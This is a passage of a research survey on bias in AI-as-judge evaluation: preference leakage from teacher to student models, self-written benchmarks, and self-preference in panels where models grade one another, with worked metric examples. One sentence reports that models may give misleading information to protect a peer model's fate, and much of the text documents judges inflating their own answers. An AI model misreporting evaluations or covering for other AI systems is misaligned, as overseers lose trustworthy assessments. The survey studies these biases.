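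To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another on two public sets of questions. For each student, the leakage is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

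where the average covers its own teacher and the rival's. The *preference leakage score* is the mean of this figure for the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the same pattern. The effect therefore appeared only in the two pairs that included Gemini. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, so neither would strongly favor its own student.

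The researchers then varied the relationship, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship between data writer and evaluator | How the researchers tested it | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged their own students | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A student of the evaluator wrote the data for a new student | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | As above, with prompts the first student had not trained on | 22.3% |
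| Same family, close versions | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the evaluators | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the evaluators | 2.8% |

The inheritance results are the most worrying for anyone choosing a neutral evaluator, because the preference was almost as strong after a second generation of training. But all the results in the table come from one pair of teachers that had already shown strong leakage, so the order of the rows is more informative than the exact percentages.

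The score is also computed without reference answers. It shows that each teacher favours its own student, but not how much of their disagreement is error and how much is taste. Either way, the choice of evaluator can decide the winner on a leaderboard.

The leakage score depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. Training the student to imitate the teacher's answers gave 23.6%, while training it on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%. Showing it a few of the teacher's answers as examples, without any training, gave −2.7%. Mixing in data from people or other models reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, with no threshold share of the teacher's data below which it vanished.

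Self-recognition, which earlier work linked to self-preference, does not seem to explain this. The three teachers recognised their students' answers about as well as chance. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers do differ in detectable ways. An evaluator can apparently respond to these differences without being able to identify the author.

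Evidence from real leaderboards is weaker. Li and colleagues compared how three Vicuna models, which they treat as students of GPT-4, ranked on two leaderboards. On average, the models ranked 1.33 places higher on the leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on the one based on human votes. Such a small gap across three models cannot establish much, especially since the two leaderboards also use different questions.

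### Models that write the test as well as grade it

An evaluator can also gain an advantage by writing the test questions. Developers have begun to use models to write tests because good ones are expensive to produce and quickly go out of date. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the translations.

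Each model came first on its own test. Self-bias is a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means self-preference. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two, where it came last, giving it a self-bias of −0.55. The averages are all close to 1 because ties were common.

This bias may arise because the texts suit the model that wrote them, because the evaluator favours its own translations, or both. The researchers isolated the effect of the texts by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. They isolated the effect of the evaluator by using texts written by people.

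| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scores the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed more bias when they both wrote the test and did the scoring than when they only wrote the test. The middle row complicates this conclusion, because Claude's combined bias is larger than the sum of its two separate biases, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 the combined bias is smaller than the bias from scoring alone. They caution that the middle row is not directly comparable because it uses different texts. The figures therefore support the claim that both sources of bias exist, but they don't show that the two simply add up.

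Each figure may also partly reflect the other models' bias towards themselves. If GPT-4.1 and Claude both raise their own rank in their own tests, Gemini's rank in those tests falls. Gemini would then seem to favour itself even if its own ranking were fair.

The texts probably suit their writers because models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. In Aymara and Bemba, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. When the models wrote English texts for translation into those two languages, the self-bias was at most 0.15 in size and sometimes negative.

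Language skill cannot be the whole explanation, though. On open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots, GPT-4.1's self-bias was nearly the same in English (−0.21) and Bemba (−0.22). Gemini's followed the expected pattern, at −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba.

Picking the 50 most varied texts out of each 200 reduced the bias from the test itself. Claude's bias was −0.21 with the 50 most repetitive texts and 0.05 with the 50 most varied, while GPT-4.1's went from −0.30 to −0.20. The benefit was smaller when the models also did the scoring: Claude's bias shrank only from −0.69 to −0.60, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Self-made tests seem safer for ranking much weaker models, since all three models ranked the same three open-weight systems in the same order on Bemba.

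### The evaluator's character and the peer's fate

An evaluator's own dispositions can affect its scores even when it has no connection to the author. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), an informal study published in November, had models trained to have different characters score identical stories. The evaluator's character shifted the scores, but evaluators favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Belonging to the same family also didn't help an evaluator recognise the author's character. This fits the other evidence that evaluators can differ without favouritism, although a single informal study is weak evidence.

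An evaluator's opinions can have a much larger effect. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were. A model could give 6 or 7 out of 7 to a bare assertion of something it had been trained to believe, and 1 or 2 to a well-made argument for the opposite view, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. All 15 models tested had this bias. An evaluator's own answers will usually express its opinions, so this bias can look like self-preference.

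Consequences for the author may also affect the evaluation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models may give misleading information to protect another model, so an evaluator may misreport a peer's performance when the score determines what happens to that peer.

### What hiding names can remove

Hiding names removes the effect of labels and takes almost no effort. Concealing authorship is harder when a model revises its own draft, because the model can often tell from the task whose work it is reading. Hiding names also does not remove the style, the opinions or the effects of shared training data from the answer.

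Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the style as well. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their reasoning. Each then compared its own answer with another model's when exactly one of the two was right. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, but its win rate according to the answer key was 66%.

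The researchers then replaced two words in the evaluator's own explanation with synonyms. Evaluators became worse at recognising their own answers and better at rejecting the wrong ones. People rated 500 original and altered versions as equal in quality, and the same edits had much less effect on evaluators judging other models' answers, which suggests that lower quality doesn't explain the result. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar benefit.

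A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When the evaluator paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own style, it recognised its own answer more often and favoured its own wrong answers more. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the evaluator picking the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. Poor paraphrases of the rival's correct answers could also have contributed. Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, attaching the evaluator's to the rival's correct choice and the rival's to the evaluator's choice. The three stronger models then chose the correct answer more often, so style still influenced them when it conflicted with their opinion.

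Disguising an answer's author cannot remove an evaluator's belief that a wrong answer is right. Mahbub and Feng therefore consider it impossible to remove self-preference completely, since the evaluator would have to judge without using its own view of what is correct.

Disguising the style also gives mixed results against preference leakage. In a rerun by Li and colleagues, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. They also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from one of its students, and calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student minus how often it wrongly chose the other model. Paraphrasing slightly widened this gap, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Correcting the scores using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

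An unrelated evaluator would avoid the leakage altogether. But most developers do not disclose what they trained their models on, so the organisers of an evaluation often cannot tell which evaluators are unrelated.

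## Panels in which every model grades every model

Organisers who cannot tell which evaluators are neutral can have every model grade every answer and compare the grades. If eight models answer a question and then grade all eight answers, each answer gets one grade from its author and seven from other models. Those eight grades are for the same answer, so a gap between them cannot come from the answer's quality. The 64 grades form a square table with one row for each author and one column for each evaluator, and the self-grades lie on the diagonal.

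A model can get a high grade on the diagonal because it writes good answers, which raises its whole row, or because it grades leniently, which raises its whole column. Self-preference is whatever remains on the diagonal after adjusting for both. Researchers adjust for them in several ways, and the choice of method affects which models look biased.

### Eight models and 620 medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, ran a panel of this kind at Stanford University with two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Its 620 questions come from the dataset published with *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). The questions cover 30 specialties and were originally asked by practising US doctors using OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians.

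Each model answered every question once. It then received all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order, and scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Finally, it ranked the eight answers from best to worst, with no ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

The same models also played the doctor in 200 scenarios based on clinical teaching cases, while Mistral Small, a model from outside the panel, played the patient. Each conversation had eight turns, four from each side, and the models graded it after every two turns. The study includes 4,960 judgments of answers, 6,400 of conversations and 2,400 for two further checks, or 13,760 in all.

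### Three measures that disagree

Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference in three ways:

Answer Rank Bias = average place from the other seven evaluators − place from the author

Answer Score Bias = score from the author − average score from the other seven evaluators

Own-Answer Win Rate = rival answers that a model ranked below its own / all rival answers it ranked

Suppose the other seven evaluators place an answer fifth on average and give it 3.5 points, while its author places it third and gives it 3.8. The rank bias is +2 places and the score bias is +0.3 points. The author ranks its answer above five of seven rivals, a win rate of 71%.

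On the medical questions, all eight models had a positive rank bias, and the average was 1.22 places. Here are five of them.

| Evaluator | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (points) | Own-Answer Win Rate | Average place it gave itself | Average place others gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 1.74 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 1.44 | 3.66 |
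| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 2.84 | 4.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 2.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 5.89 | 6.62 |

(The last two columns follow from the win rate and the rank bias. A model that ranks itself above a share w of its seven rivals gives itself an average place of 8 − 7w.)

The most biased of the eight models is GPT-5.6 Sol by rank, Gemini 3.7 Flash by score and Claude Opus 5 by win rate. Terra ranks its own answers more than two places higher than the other evaluators do, but scores them three quarters of a point lower. Strict marking of every model's answers would explain this. The study's averages imply that Terra gave its own answers about 3.7 points out of 5, while the other evaluators gave them about 4.4. If Terra gave its rivals 3.2, it would still rank itself first.

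The score bias therefore combines favouritism with general strictness. It is the right measure for checking whether a model's self-assigned score is too high, for example in a test with a pass mark, but a poor guide to whether the model's grading would unfairly deny a rival first place.

The win rate has a different problem, because it depends on how good the answers are. Opus's own rankings gave it a win rate of 99.4%, but the other evaluators gave it an average place of 2.01, which amounts to a win rate of 86%, so the gap is only about 14 points. For Terra, the gap is 32 points, with a win rate of 93.7% from its own rankings and 62% from the other evaluators'. The rank bias is exactly seven times this gap, so it resembles the DBG score from the experiments with an answer key, with the other contestants in place of neutral models.

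Qwen 3.5 122B shows the opposite combination. It gave its own answers generous scores but still ranked them near the bottom, so a reader who saw only the 30.2% win rate would think it judged itself modestly.

Ansari and colleagues use the rank bias as their main measure, which is sensible because it holds the answer fixed and is unaffected by how strictly an evaluator marks. But its size is hard to compare between models, because its maximum depends on where the other evaluators rank the model. They placed Opus at 2.01, so its rank bias could not exceed 1.01, and it reached 0.97, whereas Sol's could have reached 3.68.

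A weak evaluator can also produce a positive rank bias without favouring itself. An evaluator that ranks at random gives every answer an average place of 4.5, so if its own answers belong near the bottom, it ranks them better than it should. If Qwen 3.5 122B had agreed with the others two thirds of the time and guessed the rest, its rank bias would have been about +0.7, close to the actual figure. Guessing can't explain the results for the two GPT models. The others placed Sol's answers near the middle, where guessing barely changes the rank bias, and Terra's above the middle, where guessing would have lowered it.

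### Checks on the medical result

The five criteria might have rewarded a style that some models share, so Ansari and colleagues asked for rankings on overall quality, without criteria, for 100 of the questions. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, about the same as before. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs and on the best answer 87.1% of the time, although all eight places matched in only 16.1% of cases. Correcting for the order of the answers did not change the average either.

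Naming the model that wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions, so hiding names does not remove the bias in this panel. This result contrasts with the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which an "own" label raised an evaluator's scores. But that label directly identified the evaluator's own work, while a product name does so only if the model knows which product it is.

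*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that models often cannot clearly identify themselves when queried through an API, the interface that developers use. Four chatbots strongly associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, but this preference vanished when the researchers queried the models through the API. When the researchers told one model that it was another, its preference followed the assigned identity.

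Medical specialty made little difference to the rank bias, which ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. Randomly shuffling the specialty labels produced as much variation. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot show whether models also favour other models from the same company.

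The conversations gave a smaller bias, with no clear trend by length: 0.57 places after two turns, 0.53 after four, 0.62 after six and 0.61 after eight. The win rates changed much more. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first overall after two turns and last after eight, and its win rate in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias was positive throughout, at 0.62 after two turns and 0.41 after eight. Opus's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4% as its conversations improved. Win rate is therefore a misleading measure of self-preference, because it also changes with the quality of the conversations.

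Longer answers did better: among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places and 0.59 points, and in the conversations with a gain of between 1.66 and 3.00 places. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail. But in *The Unreliable Judges*, a preprint that compared 71 human experts with six language models as graders, the models gave longer answers higher scores and the experts did not. Long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with the wrong questions.

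A preference for longer answers that all evaluators share cannot explain the self-preference, since each answer has the same length for every evaluator. Length could contribute if the evaluators that favor longer answers more strongly also write longer ones. The evidence on this is mixed. When an answer was twice as long as usual for its author, the rank bias was about half a place lower for the medical questions but 0.24 to 0.33 places higher for the conversations.

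### Self-votes and the order of the models

Self-preference also affects the panel's ranking of the models. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a better average place than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.92 versus 4.30) but came first in 1.3% of rankings, compared with 8.3% for Sol. Ansari and colleagues infer that Flash was consistent and Sol more variable.

Sol's votes for itself are part of the explanation. Sol ranked its own answers 1.74 on average, so it must have ranked itself first on at least a quarter of the questions. Those first-place votes account for at least 3.3 of the 8.3 points, and possibly all of them. Without self-votes, Sol's average place worsens to about 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 5, which had been just behind it, moves ahead at about 4.5.

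Excluding self-votes is a simple correction for any panel, but it does not remove favouritism between models from the same company. It also leaves each author with a slightly different set of evaluators, so an especially strict evaluator lowers every author's average score except its own. Strictness does not affect rankings, but average scores need an adjustment for each evaluator's leniency.

### What the panel can show without doctors

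Ansari and colleagues published before completing their blinded physician review, so the panel shows that the evaluators disagree but not which of them are wrong. When Terra ranks its own answers two places above the consensus, the ranking may reflect self-preference, or it may be medically correct and the other seven wrong.

If a single correct ranking of the eight answers exists, the models as a group overrated their own answers. The places in any such ranking add up to 36, but the average places that the eight models gave their own answers add up to only 27.5. The difference is 8.5 places, or an average of nearly 1.1 per model. (The rank bias is slightly larger, at 1.22, because a model that moves its own answer up also pushes its rivals down.) This total does not show how much each model overrated itself. The conclusion fails if good doctors could reasonably prefer different answers,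 because then there is no single correct ranking.

Each model wrote one answer per question, and each evaluator graded each answer once under each condition. The study therefore does not measure how much the results would change if the models answered or graded again.

### Panels that allow for leniency

Another recent panel points to the same model. In *K-Bench* (2026), nine models each carried out 178 scientific tasks that users had submitted to a commercial research assistant. Three models opened the resulting files and scored the work from 0 to 10. Two of these evaluators, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also contestants. Their self-preference was defined as

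(own score for itself − own average for the others) − (peers' score for it − peers' average for the others)

The first bracket removes the effect of the evaluator's strictness, because a strict evaluator lowers both terms. The second removes the effect of the work's quality. Grok's self-preference was 0.11 points and Sol's was 0.83, about twice Sol's winning margin of 0.42 over Claude Opus 5.

Sol gave itself a lower score (7.90) than its two peers gave it (8.01 and 8.20). On Answer Score Bias alone, it would have appeared to underrate itself slightly, as Terra did in the medical panel. But Sol gave Opus only 6.40, while the other two gave Opus 8.15 and 8.29. Both of them ranked Opus first, so Sol came first overall only because of its own scores.

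The same adjustment can remove an apparent self-preference. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well 25 models support people in crisis, Llama 4 Maverick seemed to overrate itself because it was lenient to every model. Once the researchers removed that leniency, its score for its own family was slightly lower than expected. Neither of the other two evaluators, from Anthropic and Google, showed material self-preference.

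Subtracting averages does not fully solve the problem of weak evaluators. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), eleven open-weight models graded one another's answers to questions about images. Even after adjusting for how well each model answered and how leniently it graded, the study found that all eleven favoured their own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. The smallest model also gave the least accurate answers when it saw the whole image, so its 12.9 points may partly reflect weak grading, as with the two undiscriminating evaluators in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. Whatever the cause, letting this model grade itself in a benchmark would inflate its score.

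### Panels that find no clear self-preference

*MedEvalArena* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) also used a medical panel, but the models wrote exam questions and judged whether one another's questions were valid. Evaluators were up to 11 percentage points more favourable to questions from their own model family, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The task may leave less room for preference because the models judged whether a question was logically sound and medically accurate, not which of eight acceptable answers was best. An 11-point effect would matter if real, so this is weak evidence that no bias exists.

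Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, provides stronger evidence against self-preference. He rebuilt three panels from a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, scientific paper or film. The self-preference term is the average of the five diagonal cells, where a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty. It was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled figure was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6).

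The models did all strongly prefer text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Any preference a model had for its own text was far smaller. Żatuchin calculates that the three panels together had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 points, so they could have missed a smaller one.

The difference from the medical panel may come from what the texts contain. A product description restates facts that the evaluator can see, whereas a medical answer also contains its author's opinion about what to do, which the author is likely to share when it evaluates the answer. A fourth panel that Żatuchin re-analysed fits this explanation. Its models wrote passages answering a factual question and then chose which passage to rely on, and the self-preference term was 14.8 points. He notes that in this design a model's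 own text is also the text that agrees with it. The panel had only four models, and they favoured text from their own model family about as much as text they had written themselves.

His analysis also shows how a panel can exaggerate its certainty. Treating all 21,828 choices as separate evidence would have made the pooled effect look highly significant. But the cells of the table varied much more than chance in the individual choices could explain, so the number of models matters more than the number of choices. With k models, n choices per cell, a typical share p and unexplained variation σ between cells, the standard error is

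√((σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1))

With Żatuchin's values of 0.037 for σ and 0.7 for p, five models and 200 choices per cell give a standard error of 2.5 points. Raising the number of choices to 3,000 per cell lowers it to 1.9. Using eight models with 200 choices per cell also lowers it to 1.9, with about a sixth as many choices in total.

The same caution applies to the medical panel. Its 95% confidence interval for the average rank bias, 1.18 to 1.26 places, reflects the variation between questions for these eight models. Treating the eight as a sample of all models widens the interval to roughly 0.5 to 2.0 places. The average bias is still clearly positive, but its size for another set of models is quite uncertain.

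### Image captions and 1.3 million scores

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models each write one-sentence captions for the same 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

To allow for differences in evaluators' leniency and authors' quality, the researchers standardised the table of average scores in two steps. They first subtracted the mean of each evaluator's scores and divided by their standard deviation, then did the same with the 12 results for each author. The resulting number on the diagonal, where a model grades itself, is its "philautia score", from the Greek for self-love. It was positive for all 12 models, with and without the reference captions. With the captions, it ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B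 to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B.

Philautia scores measure how unusual a model's rating of its own captions is, not how many points it adds. With 12 evaluators, the highest possible score is about 3.3. A model would reach it if the other 11 gave its captions identical ratings and it rated them higher, whether by one point or fifty. A single outlying evaluator can also distort the result. LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen's captions very low scores, which increased the spread of Qwen's scores and made its self-rating look less unusual. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's philautia score nearly doubled, to 0.93.

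The reference captions did not reliably reduce self-preference. With them, GPT-4o's self-preference score was lower (0.55, compared with 1.08 without them), but Gemini 2.5 Pro's was higher (2.64, compared with 1.84). LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later models that had reused parts of its training data or methods. This is consistent with the preference leakage found in text, but the developers of several other models in the panel have not disclosed enough to make a similar comparison.

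Koyama and colleagues then combined five of the evaluators, with weights fitted to human ratings of other captions. InternVL scored its own captions 3.03 without references, but the combination scored them only 0.34. The combination gave LLaVA-OneVision's captions a low score of −0.90, although that model was one of the five evaluators. The combination's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's did on one benchmark and slightly less well on another, so it reduced bias with little loss of accuracy.

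### When users ask a model for advice

A model can also favour its maker without grading any answers. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their own companies' products against competitors' for uses such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. They compared the rankings with benchmark results, an outside standard that the medical panel lacked. The models placed their own companies' products 0.2 places higher on average than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models favoured their own company most.

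This is much less than the 1.22 places in the medical panel, but the two figures measure different things. The medical evaluators read eight unsigned answers, while the models in the audit ranked named products from prior knowledge. The audit's result also depends on the benchmarks that define a fair ranking. A shift of 0.2 places is small for a typical recommendation, but it could decide the order of two otherwise nearly tied products.

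## Re-analyses in which a change of metric changes the ranking

The ten-question example used invented agents to show that a change of metric can change the winner. Researchers have found the same in real data by calculating a second score from recorded answers. Some of these re-analyses measure how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answer is right, and others measure how closely AI judges match people or an answer key.

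### Why more accurate models look better calibrated

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a model's ECE and Brier scores also improve when it gets more answers right. They therefore object when developers treat a lower score as evidence of better calibration, as developers often do when comparing two models.

Their simplest case is a model that states the same confidence q for every answer and is right a share a of the time. Its average penalty is

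Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If the stated confidence q is above 0.5, the factor (1 − 2q) is negative, and the score falls (improves) as accuracy rises. Suppose two models state 90% confidence every time, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 − 0.48 = 0.33 and 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, and their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10. The second model looks far better calibrated, although neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If q is below 0.5, the score rises (worsens) as accuracy rises. If both models always stated 20%, they would score 0.40 and 0.52, and the more accurate one would look worse.

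This can happen even when confidence varies. If two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, and the same distribution on their wrong ones, the Brier score is still a linear function of accuracy. In real data, Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models on five datasets and found that larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67).

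### Three controls for accuracy

The researchers therefore compared the models again after equalising what they were scored on, in three ways.

The strictest control keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have identical accuracy on them. This control kept a median of 78% of the questions.

Another control keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers. If model A is right 80% of the time and model B 50%, each of A's right answers counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each of its wrong answers 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. This lowers A's weighted accuracy to 50%, the same as B's.

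The last control pools both models' answers and has each model estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. This requires new verdicts from the models, and because each model evaluates its own answers as well as the other's, self-preference can affect the result.

Here are the Brier scores of two sizes of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, when the researchers asked each model to state its confidence as a number.

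| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control (accuracy 41.4% and 71.7%) | 0.312 | 0.205 | 72B |
| Same outcomes on the same questions | 0.257 | 0.267 | 7B |
| Reweighted to equal accuracy | 0.312 | 0.387 | 7B |
| Shared pool of answers | 0.279 | 0.183 | 72B |

The raw and reweighted scores imply that the larger model's average penalty was about 0.04 on its right answers and 0.64 on its wrong ones. A wrong answer given with 80% confidence gets a penalty of 0.64. The larger model's raw score was good because it made fewer mistakes, but it was still very confident in the ones it made.

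Three of the eight pairs compared a small model with a large one from the same family (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS). The other five compared the same model with more and with less reasoning. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and FreshQA, test factual knowledge, and the other three, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and part of LiveBench, test reasoning. Yang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model for a number, by reading the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its answer, and by having it answer ten times and counting how often the answer matched the first one. The eight pairs, five datasets and three measures give 120 cases.

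A control reversed the ranking in 0% to 65% of cases, depending on the setting. The highest rate came from comparing reasoning modes using the shared pool and the ten-answer measure of confidence. On ECE, at least one of the three controls changed the winner in 71.7% of the 120 cases.

That last figure overstates how unstable the rankings are, because each case had three chances to reverse. If every control had been a coin flip, 87.5% of cases would have had at least one reversal. When each control and both metrics are counted separately, 265 of 720 comparisons (37%) reversed. Some of those were near-ties. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 (17% of all comparisons) stayed reversed in at least 95% of the draws. Reversals were also much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points.

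### Whether accuracy belongs in the score

A reversal doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong. Suppose model A always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while model B always states 60% and is right 50% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and B has an ECE of 0.10. Reweighting A to 50% accuracy leaves its stated confidence at 80%, so its ECE rises to 0.30 and B ranks higher. The Brier ranking also reverses, because A's score rises from 0.16 to 0.34 while B's stays at 0.26.

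The reweighting effectively assumes that A would still have reported 80% confidence on questions it got right only half the time. A well-calibrated model would presumably have lowered its confidence. Yang and colleagues list an assumption of this kind, but the example suggests that it can determine the result.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue more broadly for leaving accuracy in. Users want probabilities that lead to good decisions, and calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for that, as the conclave example showed. They would compare systems only on proper scores and use calibration measures only during development, to check whether a system needs correcting.

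This is persuasive as advice on choosing a system, at least when the systems give probabilities for the same events. When each model states confidence in its own answers, the events differ from model to model, and an agent can get a good Brier score by being reliably wrong, as the agent that answered "banana" did. A shared pool solves this because every model assesses the same answers. It is also the closest of the three controls to what an AI judge does, and in the TriviaQA example its ranking matched the raw one.

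The other two controls suit the narrower claim that one model is better than another at assigning low confidence to its wrong answers. A raw Brier score can't support that claim. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) similarly warn in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* that a complex model can achieve a low Brier or log penalty through high accuracy alone.

The choice of metric can also change the ranking of judges that state their confidence. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers with one objectively correct answer in each. Qwen3-235B had the best accuracy (77.4%, against 76.9% for DeepSeek-R1) and the best ECE (0.118 against 0.121). DeepSeek-R1 had the best Brier score (0.13 against 0.16) and the best log score (0.42 against 0.52). The difference in accuracy is only two pairs, so the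 two judges are effectively tied on accuracy and ECE. DeepSeek-R1's advantage on the Brier and log scores probably comes from better resolution, since its confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a better Brier score than GPT-4.1 (0.26 against 0.29), even though it chose correctly only 39% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%.

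The ranking also depended on how confidence was measured. When Tian and colleagues ran each judge ten times and used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence, DeepSeek-R1 came first on accuracy, ECE, Brier score and log score. A protocol that specifies a metric's formula but not the source of the probabilities therefore does not determine which judge ranks first.

### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

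Most studies of AI judges report how often a judge's verdict matches a human label or an answer key. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares this raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It uses about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, drawn from nine providers, on three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, labeled with human preferences), JudgeBench, and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer).

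On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. The average gap was 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.484 | 0.920 | 0.782 |
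| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.868 | 0.715 |

Ranking the models by kappa instead of raw agreement changes the winner on two of the three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the winner changes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, it changes from Gemini to Claude Opus 4.6.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench chance can explain only a small part of it. They describe MT-Bench's three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) as balanced, which puts chance agreement at about one third. A raw agreement of 0.85 would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78, but they equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48.

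Ties may account for most of the difference between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues left out comparisons that people called ties when calculating raw agreement, but seem to have included them in kappa. If people call a fifth of comparisons ties, a judge never does, and the two agree on 85% of the rest, they agree on 68% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.47, close to the reported values. If so, the gap mostly reflects judges and people disagreeing about when two answers are equally good, and chance agreement explains little of it.

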